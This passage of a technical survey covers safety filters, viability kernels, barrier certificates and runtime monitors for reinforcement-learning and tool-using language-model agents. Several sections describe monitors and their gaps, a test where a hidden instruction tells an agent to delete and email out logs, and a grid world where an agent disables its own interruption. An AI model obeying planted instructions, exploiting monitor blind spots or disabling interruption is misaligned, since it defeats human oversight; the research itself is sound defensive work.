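Their theorem has three parts. First, the agent stays in the kernel throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered world. Third, if a learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered world, then that policy combined with the filter comes within ε of the best return any never-failing policy can achieve.

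The third part holds because the two problems have the same optimality equation:

V(s) = max over viable a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state. The agent may choose only viable actions in the safety-critical problem. In the filtered world it may propose any action, but the filter's possible outputs are exactly the viable actions. Both problems therefore have the same equation, and the discount factor γ gives it a single solution, so the best achievable returns are equal.

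The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also places technical conditions on the sets of states and actions. To converge, the algorithm must explore the filtered environment as thoroughly as it would have to explore any other. The theorem covers the return the agent eventually reaches, not how quickly it gets there.

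The result applies to the policy and the filter together. Suppose the five-state robot earns a reward only for working. With the filter, leaning and retreating both take it from the Edge to the Floor and earn the same reward, so it may well learn (work, lean). That policy is optimal while the filter is in place but would be fatal if the agent removed the filter.

### Experiments with imperfect filters

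Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In the Goal task, the car drove to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The filters used neural networks because exact methods can handle only about six dimensions, and the car's observations had 72 in Goal and 40 in Circle.

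The value-based filter used a network's estimate of whether a proposed action was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the action and then up to 100 steps of a trained fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the car stopped without an accident. A stopped car is safe in these tasks, so this check is valid even if the network's estimates are wrong.

Oh and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than the two comparison methods. One of those limited the expected cost of violations, and the other ended an episode after a violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the rest, which the theorem does not predict, possibly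 because it wasted less time crashing into the wall.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy. It excludes any accidents the fallback policy had during its earlier two million steps of training in the simulator.

### Filters based on less than the whole kernel

Only the optimality result needs the whole kernel. For safety, the filter can use any set in which the agent is always able to stay. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) defines a control constraint as a set of state-action pairs in which each pair leads to a state that also has a pair in the set. For the robot, staying in Off and docking from the Floor form a control constraint. A filter that allows only these two pairs keeps the robot safe when it starts in either state, but never lets it work. The largest control constraint is the set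 of all viable actions.

A designer who wants to filter only one policy needs even less. Suppose a car's policy proposes steering straight ahead, at 0 degrees, but only angles from 2 to 6 degrees avoid an obstacle. The filter picks the allowed angle closest to the proposal. To pick 2 degrees, it must allow 2 and forbid every other angle from −2 to 2. It can wrongly allow 9 degrees without harm, because it will never pick 9 for this policy.

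Massiani and colleagues use "critical set" for the angles that the filter has to forbid. They prove that a filter makes the same corrections as one based on all viable actions if and only if it allows the best viable action and forbids the critical set. However, the critical set depends on the policy, so a filter that meets this smaller requirement isn't guaranteed to keep every policy safe. If the designer installs a new policy that proposes 9 degrees, the same filter will let the car hit the obstacle.

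Knowing the policy makes the filter easier to learn. The agent can follow its policy while the current version of the filter corrects its actions. If the filter wrongly allows a critical action, the agent will eventually try it and fail, and the filter can then exclude it. In a simulation of the hovering spaceship, learning the filter took 196 samples and four failures. The learned filter still left out 43 percent of the viable state-action pairs, but its corrections differed from the best ones by only 2 percent of the range of actions on average. When the policy chose actions at random, every viable pair mattered, and the learned filter left out only 9 percent of them.

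### Learning a filter and a model together

Even four failures may be too many for an expensive machine. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) describes a method in which most of the failures happen in a learned model. The method starts with recorded data and a definition of failure. It trains several networks to predict what each action will do, and treats the predictions as unreliable wherever the networks disagree. It then trains a filter inside this model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The agent practises in the real environment with the filter on, the new data improve the model, and the next filter can be less restrictive.

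In effect, the method adds everything unfamiliar to the failure set. This is cautious, but if the five-state robot had no data about the Edge, the filter would forbid working, and the robot would never collect that data. Where states vary continuously, the model can often predict a little beyond its data, so the familiar region can grow. Eisele and colleagues say that growing it efficiently is still difficult in systems with many dimensions.

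The method was tested on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state dimensions. Over ten runs of each task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, and at most one failure per run with the cart. It earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods with the cart and about as much as the best of them with the walker, although a similar method with no safety mechanism earned more in both tasks. Its guarantee is weaker than a perfect filter's because it covers a limited number of steps, holds with high probability rather than certainty, and carries over to the real environment only where the model is accurate.

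### Filters for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for instance to edit files, buy goods or control equipment, and a filter can check each call before it runs. *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a monitor together with a recovery policy to produce a system called ReGuard. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) builds a filter from ordinary logs of an agent's tool calls. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) filters the list of tools a server offers to the agent. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the commands an agent sends to a simulated power grid.

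| Source | State | Failure | Response to an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Refusal to Recovery* | recent observations and actions, as text | a collision, or a shopping cart over budget | an action from the recovery policy |
| Baheri and Wei | a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has write access | a harmful call that cannot be undone | block the call and ask again, or hand over to a person |
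| Wang and colleagues | the history of tool calls and results | a catastrophic result of using a tool | remove dangerous tools in advance, or block the call |
| Zhou and colleagues | which power lines are overloaded, and by how much | any overloaded line | reject the command and ask again |

*LEANGUARD* (2026) instead edits the agent's call so that it still does what the user wanted, and proves that the edited call is allowed.

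ReGuard's driving test, in which a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles, shows why the filter needs the viability kernel and not just a list of failures. One comparison system paired a recovery policy with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a collision. The recovery policy reached the goal safely in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole time, but the pair did hardly better than the unprotected agent because the monitor often raised the alarm too late to avoid a collision. ReGuard trains its monitor on longer-term consequences. Its recovery policy succeeded in 77.3 percent of runs when it drove the whole time, compared with 85.2 percent for a system that had access to the car's exact position.

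Baheri and Wei designed their filter to work with any language model, including ones that did not exist when they built it. They accept a small, fixed probability of harm. In their main test, an agent had to change a protected file after getting confirmation, and in some episodes a hidden instruction told it to delete the logs and email them out. Without the filter, the seven agents tested caused harm in 0 to 84.7 percent of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes.

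Blocking a call and asking the model for another even helped one of the smaller models with its task. That model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the change, the model often went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. Another model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the filter ended the episode, so it was safe but never finished the task. Asking again works here because the files, unlike a moving car, stay as they are while the agent chooses another call.

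Wang and colleagues define the unsafe states as the largest set made up of the failure states and every state whose actions all lead back into the set. Taken literally, this makes every state unsafe, since every action leads to some state in the set of all states. This is the spurious solution that Castellano and colleagues found. The definition should use the smallest such set. Even then, the claim that every other state has a completely safe action holds only if the outcomes of actions are deterministic. If an agent's only action is to use a tool that causes a catastrophe half the time, its state is not unsafe by this definition, but the agent has no safe action.

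### Where the guarantee fails

A filter cannot save an agent that starts outside the kernel. A robot that is already Slipping has no viable action for the filter to substitute. When outcomes are random, Oh and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from such a state.

When a failure is reversible, however, an ordinary filter can make matters worse by blocking recovery. Zhou and colleagues studied power grids that already had overloaded lines and needed several commands to recover. A filter that accepted only commands that ended every overload at once recovered none of 21 cases, because it rejected every first step. One that accepted any command that did not noticeably raise the total overload recovered at most 9. Their own rule recovered all 21. It accepts a command if it overloads no new line and increases no existing overload by more than 5 percent. On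 a wider set of 120 runs the gap was smaller, with 96 recoveries for the total-overload rule and 120 for theirs. Because the 5 percent limit applies to each command separately, a line's overload could still grow by almost half over eight commands.

An estimated safe set that is too large also breaks the guarantee. If the filter wrongly counts Slipping as safe, it will let the robot lean, and one step later it will have no way to prevent the fall. One such mistake can be enough, because a policy that earns more reward by leaning will learn to enter that state. Learned filters do make such mistakes. ReGuard's monitor caught only 56 percent of the actions after which the recovery policy could not prevent a failure.

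Rare dangers are especially easy to miss. Baheri and Wei also tested a filter that estimated risk directly from the logs. The logs came from a careful agent and contained no harmful sequences, so the filter put the risk at zero and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their own filter avoids this by assuming the worst about any action with too little data. But it considers only the outcomes the designer has listed as possible, and the guarantee fails if the list omits a possible outcome.

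Finally, the filter has to cover everything the agent can do. If it records that the agent called "delete" but not which file, it cannot distinguish a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. Zhou and colleagues assume the agent has no way around the tool interface. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of such filters, limits its guarantees to fixed tests of what counts as harmful, so the guarantees don't cover actions the tests misjudge.

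A filter may also have only partial control over what happens. In another of ReGuard's tests, the system could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 percent for an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent for one who ignored advice that did not sound urgent.

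## Safe sets computed for the agent's current policy

A filter can keep any policy safe, but its designer must first find a set of states that the agent can stay within. This set is hard to compute for complex machines, so many designers instead look for the policy-relative safe set, which contains the states from which the agent's current policy never fails.

### Barrier certificates and safety critics

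A barrier certificate is a proof that a system starting in a given set never leaves it. To construct one for a policy π, the designer needs the policy itself, a model f of what each action does, and the failure set F. The certificate is a function b that gives each state a number and satisfies two conditions:

1. b(s) < 0 for every s in F.
2. If b(s) ≥ 0, then b(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0.

The certified states are those where b is at least zero. The first condition keeps failures out of this set and the second keeps the agent in it, so every certified state belongs to Safe(π). The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. A related tool, the control barrier function, requires only that some available action keeps the agent in the set, so engineers use it to build filters.

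Suppose a car's brakes can decelerate it at up to 8 metres per second squared, but its program always brakes at 5. A certificate for this program is b(d, v) = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. While the car brakes, its distance to the wall and the distance it needs to stop shrink at the same rate, so b stays constant. At 20 metres per second, the program needs 40 metres to stop. A car 30 metres from the wall at that speed is in the viability kernel, since full braking would stop it in 25 metres, but no certificate for this program can include that state.

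When chance plays a part, or nobody has a model of the world, designers can train a safety critic, which estimates the probability that the agent will ever fail under its current policy. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define this probability recursively:

φ(s) = 1 if s is in F, and otherwise the average of φ(s′) over the next states s′ under π

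The critic learns from records of which states the policy visited and which of those were failures. It estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each state, and the policy-relative safe set contains the states whose true value is 0.

For example, suppose the five-state robot docks or works with equal probability on the Floor, and leans with probability q at the Edge. Then φ(Floor) is half of φ(Edge), and solving the recursion gives φ(Edge) = 2q/(1 + q). If q is 1 percent, a robot at the Edge has about a 2 percent chance of ever falling. If the robot always works on the Floor, the chance is 100 percent, because it keeps returning to the Edge until it leans.

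### What one update can do

Under the policy (work, retreat), a valid certificate sets b to 1 in Off, on the Floor and at the Edge, and to −1 in Slipping and Fallen. If one training update changes the action at the Edge to leaning, the robot moves from the Edge, where b is 1, to Slipping, where b is −1, which violates the second condition. No other function can certify the Edge or the Floor, because the robot now falls from both, even though the room and the robot's body have not changed. A safety critic has the same problem, since its estimate for the Edge stays at 0 until it has trained on the new behaviour.

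A valid certificate shows whether the robot will fall as long as its policy stays the same, whereas the viability kernel shows only that the robot could retreat.

Checking one policy is also easier than computing the kernel, because the designer follows only one action from each state. Even when no exact method works, the designer can run the policy and count failures. If 300 independent runs from the same starting conditions end without a fall, the chance of a fall per run is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound doesn't depend on how many dimensions the robot has, but it applies only to runs of the tested length.

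### Updates that never shrink the safe set

Recomputing the certificate after each update shows the designer what has changed but doesn't prevent harmful changes. Yang and colleagues designed feasible policy iteration so that updates can enlarge the policy's safe set but never shrink it. In each round, the algorithm computes the current policy's expected reward and safe set, then updates the policy. For states inside the safe set, it picks the most rewarding action that keeps the agent there. For states outside, it picks the action that best prevents or delays failure.

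One way to measure delay is to score each state γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy fails and γ is a discount factor. States from which the policy never fails score 0. The algorithm can turn the robot's worst policy into its best in two rounds when γ = 0.9 and the robot is rewarded only for working.

| Round | Policy | Score of Floor | Score of Edge | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
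| Start | (work, lean) | 0.73 | 0.81 | Off |
| 1 | (dock, retreat) | 0 | 0 | Off, Floor, Edge |
| 2 | (work, retreat) | 0 | 0 | Off, Floor, Edge |

In the first round, the robot switches to docking because Off scores 0, and to retreating because the Floor scores 0.73 while Slipping scores 0.9. In the second round, it goes back to working for the reward because the Edge is now in the safe set. It cannot go back to leaning because that would take it out of the set.

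The safe set cannot shrink, because an agent that starts in the old set never leaves it under the new policy. Yang and colleagues prove that in a finite, deterministic world, the set keeps growing until it equals the viability kernel. The proof assumes that the algorithm computes every step exactly.

For larger problems, they used neural networks and counted a state as safe if its estimated score was below 0.1. This is approximate because, with γ = 0.99, a state from which the policy fails after 230 steps would count as safe. In four control tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane, the final policies never broke a constraint, while each of the four comparison methods broke one in at least one task. One of those methods left the lane in every run. In robot-navigation tasks with more dimensions, violations were close to zero.

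### Learning the largest set during training

Yu and colleagues use reachability-constrained learning to try to find the largest feasible set while the agent learns its task. The agent maximises reward where it can avoid failure and minimises its worst future violation elsewhere. Ganai and colleagues point out that the method assumes a deterministic environment and that it gives an agent outside the set no reason to avoid violations smaller than the worst one, or to get back to safety.

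The RESPO method learns the probability p(s) that even the safest policy would fail from state s. The agent mainly seeks reward, with a penalty for violations, where p(s) is low, and mainly tries to keep the discounted sum of its violations low where p(s) is high. In a deterministic environment, with a discount factor close enough to 1, this returns the agent to the feasible set whenever that is possible.

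However, RESPO learns p from the states that the current policy visits, using nearly the same recursion as an ordinary safety critic. What p measures therefore depends on how fast it is updated. The convergence proof requires p to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to become safe first. When Ganai and colleagues updated p faster, it tracked the current policy's chance of failure, and the agent became too cautious and earned little reward.

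With suitable learning rates, RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safe-learning methods that Ganai and colleagues tested, with few violations and none in a simulated running task. In another test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time while keeping their distance from each other. They never touched the walls, though they sometimes came closer together than the rules allowed. The paper leaves open how to prevent violations during training, how to guarantee safety for an agent that has only one lifetime to learn, and how to make sure that an agent doesn't forget what is safe when its task changes.

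### Restricting the updates

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses forgetting by certifying a range of policies in advance. A neural policy is determined by a list of numbers, its parameters. The designer labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The algorithm looks for a box around the current parameters in which every policy chooses a safe action wherever an unsafe one is available. After each later update, it resets any parameter outside the box to the nearest allowed value.

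Suppose one parameter θ sets the robot's probability of retreating at the Edge to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After training, θ is 3, so the probability is 95 percent. If the robot always takes its most likely action, it retreats whenever θ is positive. The box is symmetric around 3, so it runs from just above 0 to just below 6. If training on a new task pushes θ to −1, the algorithm moves it back to just above 0, and the robot still retreats.

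To certify a box for a real network, the algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs across the box. It checks whether the total probability of the m safe actions in a state is always above m/(m + 1). If so, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most likely action is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. They trained agents on one map and retrained them on another with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, only 10 percent of runs on the first map were still safe. A standard method that discourages changes to important parameters raised this to 60 percent, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100 percent. All three groups always reached the goal on the new map. In a further test, SafeAdapt did slightly worse at the new task on the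 largest map. The box is not guaranteed to contain a policy that is good at the new task.

The labels account for only the next step, which causes a problem for the five-state robot. If only Fallen counts as unsafe, leaning is labeled safe because it leads to Slipping. Slipping then has no safe action, which the method does not allow. The designer has to declare Slipping unsafe and end the run there, but they would know to do this only if they had already done the trimming that produces the viability kernel. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that future versions could take the labels from a shield.

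### Penalties large enough to make the best policy safe

Designers often subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it fails. Massiani and colleagues proved that if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe throughout the viability kernel and earns as much there as the best policy that never fails. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, bounded rewards, and a limit on how long an agent outside the kernel can take to fail.

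Suppose the robot earns 1 for working and 10 for leaning, incurs a one-time penalty p when it falls, and discounts the future by γ = 0.9 per step. From the Edge, retreating and then working whenever possible is worth 4.74. Leaning is worth 10 − 0.81p, because the robot falls two steps later. Any penalty above 6.5 therefore makes leaning the worse choice. If the slide lasted 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 48, or about 20 million with γ = 0.5, because the lower γ discounts the distant fall much more heavily.

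The designer can rarely calculate the threshold, and it may change with the task. If a new task gave a reward of 100 for leaning in the original example, a penalty of 50 would no longer be enough. Very large penalties are safe in theory but can make learning numerically unstable. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, so an agent may still fail while it is learning or if it never finds an optimal policy.

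The result does not hold for problems where the designer accepts some risk. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10 percent of the time. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes the risky and safe actions equally good, so always taking the risky one is optimal too.

Many learning methods also reward an agent for varying its actions, and a weight called the temperature sets the size of this reward. An optimal policy then gives every action some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty can remove the unsafe actions completely. A large enough penalty can make them as unlikely as the designer wants, and above some finite penalty the most likely action is always safe. Even a small probability matters, because a robot that keeps working indefinitely and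 leans on one visit in a hundred will eventually fall. After training, the agent should therefore take only its most likely action.

The reward for variety also draws the agent away from states with few viable actions, where a disturbance is more likely to be fatal. In one test, agents earned more reward the closer a simulated pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances. But if the temperature is too high, the reward for variety can outweigh the penalty. Some agents in a hopping task also learned to stand still.

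### Predicting failure from past runs

Nobody can write down a language-model agent's policy as a short table, and its environment may be just as hard to model. Several research groups therefore estimate the agent's behaviour by fitting a Markov chain to records of its past runs. The chain gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state. It contains no actions, so its probabilities combine what the agent tends to do with how the environment responds.

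*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, describes each moment by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. In one example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17 percent. The monitor uses such probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed about 80 percent of the tasks it otherwise would have. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished.

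In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied violations that build up over several harmless-looking steps, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary. They rated each moment by the sensitivity of the data the agent had read, the power of the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They sorted the combinations into five risk levels, the last of which was a violation. In communication tasks, an agent at the "elevated" level had an estimated 97 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 percent at every level.

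Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85 percent. In a state like Slipping, by contrast, failure is certain whatever the robot does. An agent that has read a confidential file can still decide not to send the email, so its state may well be in the viability kernel. The 97 percent describes what this agent usually does next, which is useful for a monitor because there is still time to stop the agent.

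Their monitor caught 36 of 38 test runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and wrongly flagged 13. They also calculate that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left running, because in their chain every risk level has some chance of leading to a worse one. The actual runs lasted at most 25 steps, and only 4 of the 90 system-administration runs contained a violation.

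All these runs used the same model, Claude Sonnet, so the probabilities may be wrong for any other model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their monitor "policy-agnostic", meaning that it can watch any kind of agent, but its probabilities still come from the runs it has learned from. Suppose the five-state robot docks half the time, and a new model raises its probability of leaning from 1 to 50 percent. The chance of a fall from the Edge rises from 2 to 67 percent, but a monitor trained on the old model would still estimate it at 2 percent.

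Some of what a monitor has learned may still apply after the model changes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a single map of possible steps from the runs of four language models on the same set of tasks. The map could reproduce every model's runs in full. They conclude that the software around the model shapes the pattern of steps more than the model does. But the two versions of the robot also share a map, since both sometimes lean and sometimes retreat, yet their chances of falling are very different.

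After replacing the model, a designer could keep the old states and re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether recorded runs fit a chain and measures how uncertain the chain's probabilities are, which could show when the old chain no longer applies. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) guarantees that its learned monitors converge to an ideal one, but more runs of the old model would not show how the new model behaves. *PrefixGuard* (2026) needs only a record of whether each run succeeded or failed, so nobody has to label every state for the new model.

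### Whose knowledge defines a failure

Many of these methods learn to avoid failures by first causing some. Learning without doing harm is called safe exploration, and it is usually defined as the agent making no accidental mistakes while it learns. In an online exchange among AI safety researchers, one objected that this definition doesn't specify who decides what counts as an accident. An engineer would count any unintended failure, while for the agent an accident would be an outcome it did not intend. The agent's version presupposes that it has intentions, and it makes avoiding accidents just a matter of competence. This researcher preferred to define safe exploration as reducing the harm from trying things in one run to learn something for later runs, such as crashing a real car to get data about crashes.

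A second researcher defended the engineer's point of view for current systems. Engineers already know that a car should not crash, and they can use that knowledge to guide its training so that it never has to crash to learn this. Shields work this way. But the researcher agreed that a definition based on an outside engineer's judgement makes little sense for very powerful AI systems.

A third participant, who had worked on the Safety Gym tasks, doubted that a sharp line separates accidents from other outcomes. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but its owner would also like to prevent wear on its joints, which isn't an accident. A designer could add accumulated wear to the state and limit it, but would have to choose the limit.

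The second researcher's account best fits the methods described here, because people outside the agent supply the failure set or the success label, and those people can disagree. In one of Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent is supposed to press a button that disables an interruption before it heads for its goal. An engineer who wanted to keep being able to interrupt the agent would put the states with the interruption disabled into the failure set, and the same algorithm would then teach the agent not to press the button.

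## Worst case: the agent's own policies and other actors

A designer who knows nothing about an agent's policy, and has no filter to correct it, can still call a state safe if nothing the agent can do from there leads to failure. The set of these states is called the invariance kernel, and it gives the strictest definition of a safe state that does not depend on the agent's future policy. The guarantee holds even if the agent's program has a bug, an intruder has replaced it, or it tries to cause a failure.

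To compute the kernel in a finite world, the designer starts with the failure states as the unsafe set, adds every state with at least one action that leads into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the five-state robot, the designer starts with Fallen and then adds Slipping, the Edge and the Floor, which leaves only Off in the kernel. The procedure for the viability kernel, by contrast, removes a state only when all its actions lead to unsafe states.

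*A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) computes both kernels from the shortest and longest times the robot could last before falling. The shortest time is one step from Slipping, two from the Edge, three from the Floor and infinite from Off. The longest time is one step from Slipping and infinite from the other three. A state belongs to the invariance kernel if its shortest time is infinite, and to the viability kernel if its longest time is infinite. The same times also give the kernels for any shorter horizon, so the designer doesn't have to store a separate set for each one.

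### What new abilities do to the two kernels

Suppose an engineer gives an agent new actions without changing what its old actions do or which states count as failures. The agent can still follow every policy it could follow before. If one of those policies avoided failure from some state, it still does, so no state leaves the viability kernel.

The invariance kernel changes in the opposite direction. If every policy in the enlarged class avoids failure from a state, then so do all the old policies, because they belong to that class. The state was therefore in the old invariance kernel already, and new actions cannot add a state to it. With A for the old set of actions and A′ for the larger one, the result is

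Viab(A) ⊆ Viab(A′) and Inv(A′) ⊆ Inv(A)

Two new actions show both effects in the robot's world. "Grab rail" takes the robot from Slipping back to the Edge, and "wake" takes it from Off to the Floor.

| The robot's actions | Viability kernel | Invariance kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off, Floor, Edge | Off |
| With "grab rail" | Off, Floor, Edge, Slipping | Off |
| With "wake" | Off, Floor, Edge | empty |
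| With both | Off, Floor, Edge, Slipping | empty |
| Without "lean" | Off, Floor, Edge | Off, Floor, Edge |
| Without "work" | Off, Floor, Edge | Off, Floor |
| Without "retreat" | Off, Floor | Off |

A robot that is Slipping can survive by grabbing the rail, but it can also choose not to. The robot doesn't need to wake to stay safe, and being able to wake empties the invariance kernel, because a robot in its dock can now wake, work, lean and fall.

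A state's safety depends on the agent's policy if the state is in the viability kernel but not in the invariance kernel. The original robot has two such states, the Floor and the Edge. With both new actions it has four, every state except Fallen. New abilities can add states to this group but can't remove any, so a designer can conclude less from the state alone as an agent becomes able to do more.

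The proof fails if the new equipment changes the effects of the old actions. A heavy gripping arm might make the robot tip over when it retreats, and the Edge would then no longer be in the viability kernel.

To make more states safe under every policy, the designer has to remove some of the agent's abilities. How much this limits the robot's usefulness depends on its task. A robot that only has to work near the drop loses nothing if the designer removes leaning. Removing "work" makes the Floor safe but leaves the robot unable to do its job, and removing "retreat" makes matters worse.

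Agents often need dangerous abilities to do their tasks. A surgical robot that can cut out a tumour can also cut an artery, so no state in which it is ready to operate belongs to its invariance kernel. A parked car with fuel in its tank is also outside its kernel if it can reach a wall. The definition cannot distinguish a careful surgeon from a careless one, and it is most practical when the task doesn't require the dangerous ability. A filter restricts the agent less than removing an ability does, because it blocks an action only in the states where that action is dangerous.

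### Access rights on a computer

Computer security has used a definition of this kind since the 1970s. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes the permissions on a computer as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as the right to read or own it. A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For instance, if Sam owns a file, a command lets Sam give Joe the right to read it.

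Harrison and colleagues say a command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that lacked it. This counts as a leak even if the same command then deletes the right, because in a real system a program could copy the file in the meantime. A configuration is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. If the matrix is the state, the commands are the actions and a leak is the failure, the safe configurations form an invariance kernel.

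Working backwards from the failures always ends in a finite world, but here commands can keep creating subjects, so there is no limit to the number of possible matrices. An analyst who tried all sequences of commands, shortest first, would eventually find a leak if there was one, but would search forever if there was none. Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety of a configuration is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a leak is possible.

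Their proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. One command carries out each step of the machine, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can classify every starting matrix as safe or unsafe.

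The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, and some restricted models have an algorithm that always works:

- If no command can create anything, the number of matrices is finite and safety is decidable. But Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is complete for polynomial space, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long.
- If each command performs a single operation, safety is also decidable. Harrison and colleagues describe these systems as "not terribly realistic", since a program could not even create a file and become its owner in one command.
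- In the take-grant model, subjects can pass on rights only by a few fixed rules. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing in 1976 that the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

Safety is undecidable even in the monotonic case, where nothing can be deleted or destroyed, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, lecture notes from Purdue University. The problem is hard because new subjects can be created and the commands are flexible enough to use them for computation.

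Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the undecidability theorem. One was that the proof about single-operation commands ignored deletions. They repaired the proof, and its result stands. They also questioned the definition of a leak. Suppose a program starts with the right to read a file, loses it and later gets it back. The original definition counts this as a leak, because the right was missing just before the command that restored it. Tripunitara and Li think the 1976 paper probably meant to count only rights that were missing at the start, and they show that safety in this sense is undecidable too.

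Harrison and colleagues also found that, by the strict definition, almost any system that allows sharing is unsafe, because the owner of a file can always give away the right to read it. To make the test useful, they advise first removing the owner from the matrix, along with any other "reliable" subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The test then covers everything that the remaining subjects could do, but its result depends on an assumption about how the trusted people will behave, which can't be checked from the matrix.

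### When others can act too

Trusted and untrusted users share the same system, and most agents likewise share their world with people, machines or weather that they do not control. A designer can then require that the agent has some policy that works against everything the others might do. Let σ be the behaviour of all the other actors together. The discriminating kernel is

Disc = { s : for some policy π and every behaviour σ, x(t; s, π, σ) ∉ F for every t ≥ 0 }

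The discriminating kernel is the set of states from which the agent has some policy that keeps the system safe whatever the other actors do. It treats the agent as the viability kernel does and everyone else as the invariance kernel does. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) note in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* that it reduces to the viability kernel if nobody else can act. If the agent has only one policy, the kernel contains the states that are safe under that policy whatever the others do. Giving the other actors new abilities can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, because the agent's policy then has to work against more behaviours.

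The definition is incomplete until it specifies who moves first and who sees what. Suppose that when the robot is at the Edge, a person may push or pull it, and the robot can brace against only one of these. If it braces correctly, it gets back to the Floor; otherwise it slips. A robot that feels the person's movement before it braces can always respond correctly, so the Edge is safe. If the robot has to brace first, no single choice works against both movements. The person can choose the other movement, so only Off and the Floor are safe.

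Viability theory has a name for each version. According to *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, the agent can see the disturbance's current action in the discriminating kernel but not in the leadership kernel. Kaynama and colleagues recommend that in discrete time, a cautious designer let the disturbance move second, with knowledge of the agent's choice. The order matters less in continuous time, because the agent sees the effects of the other actor's choice immediately and can respond arbitrarily fast. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) notes that in its setting the result is the same whichever side gets the advantage of seeing the other's choice.

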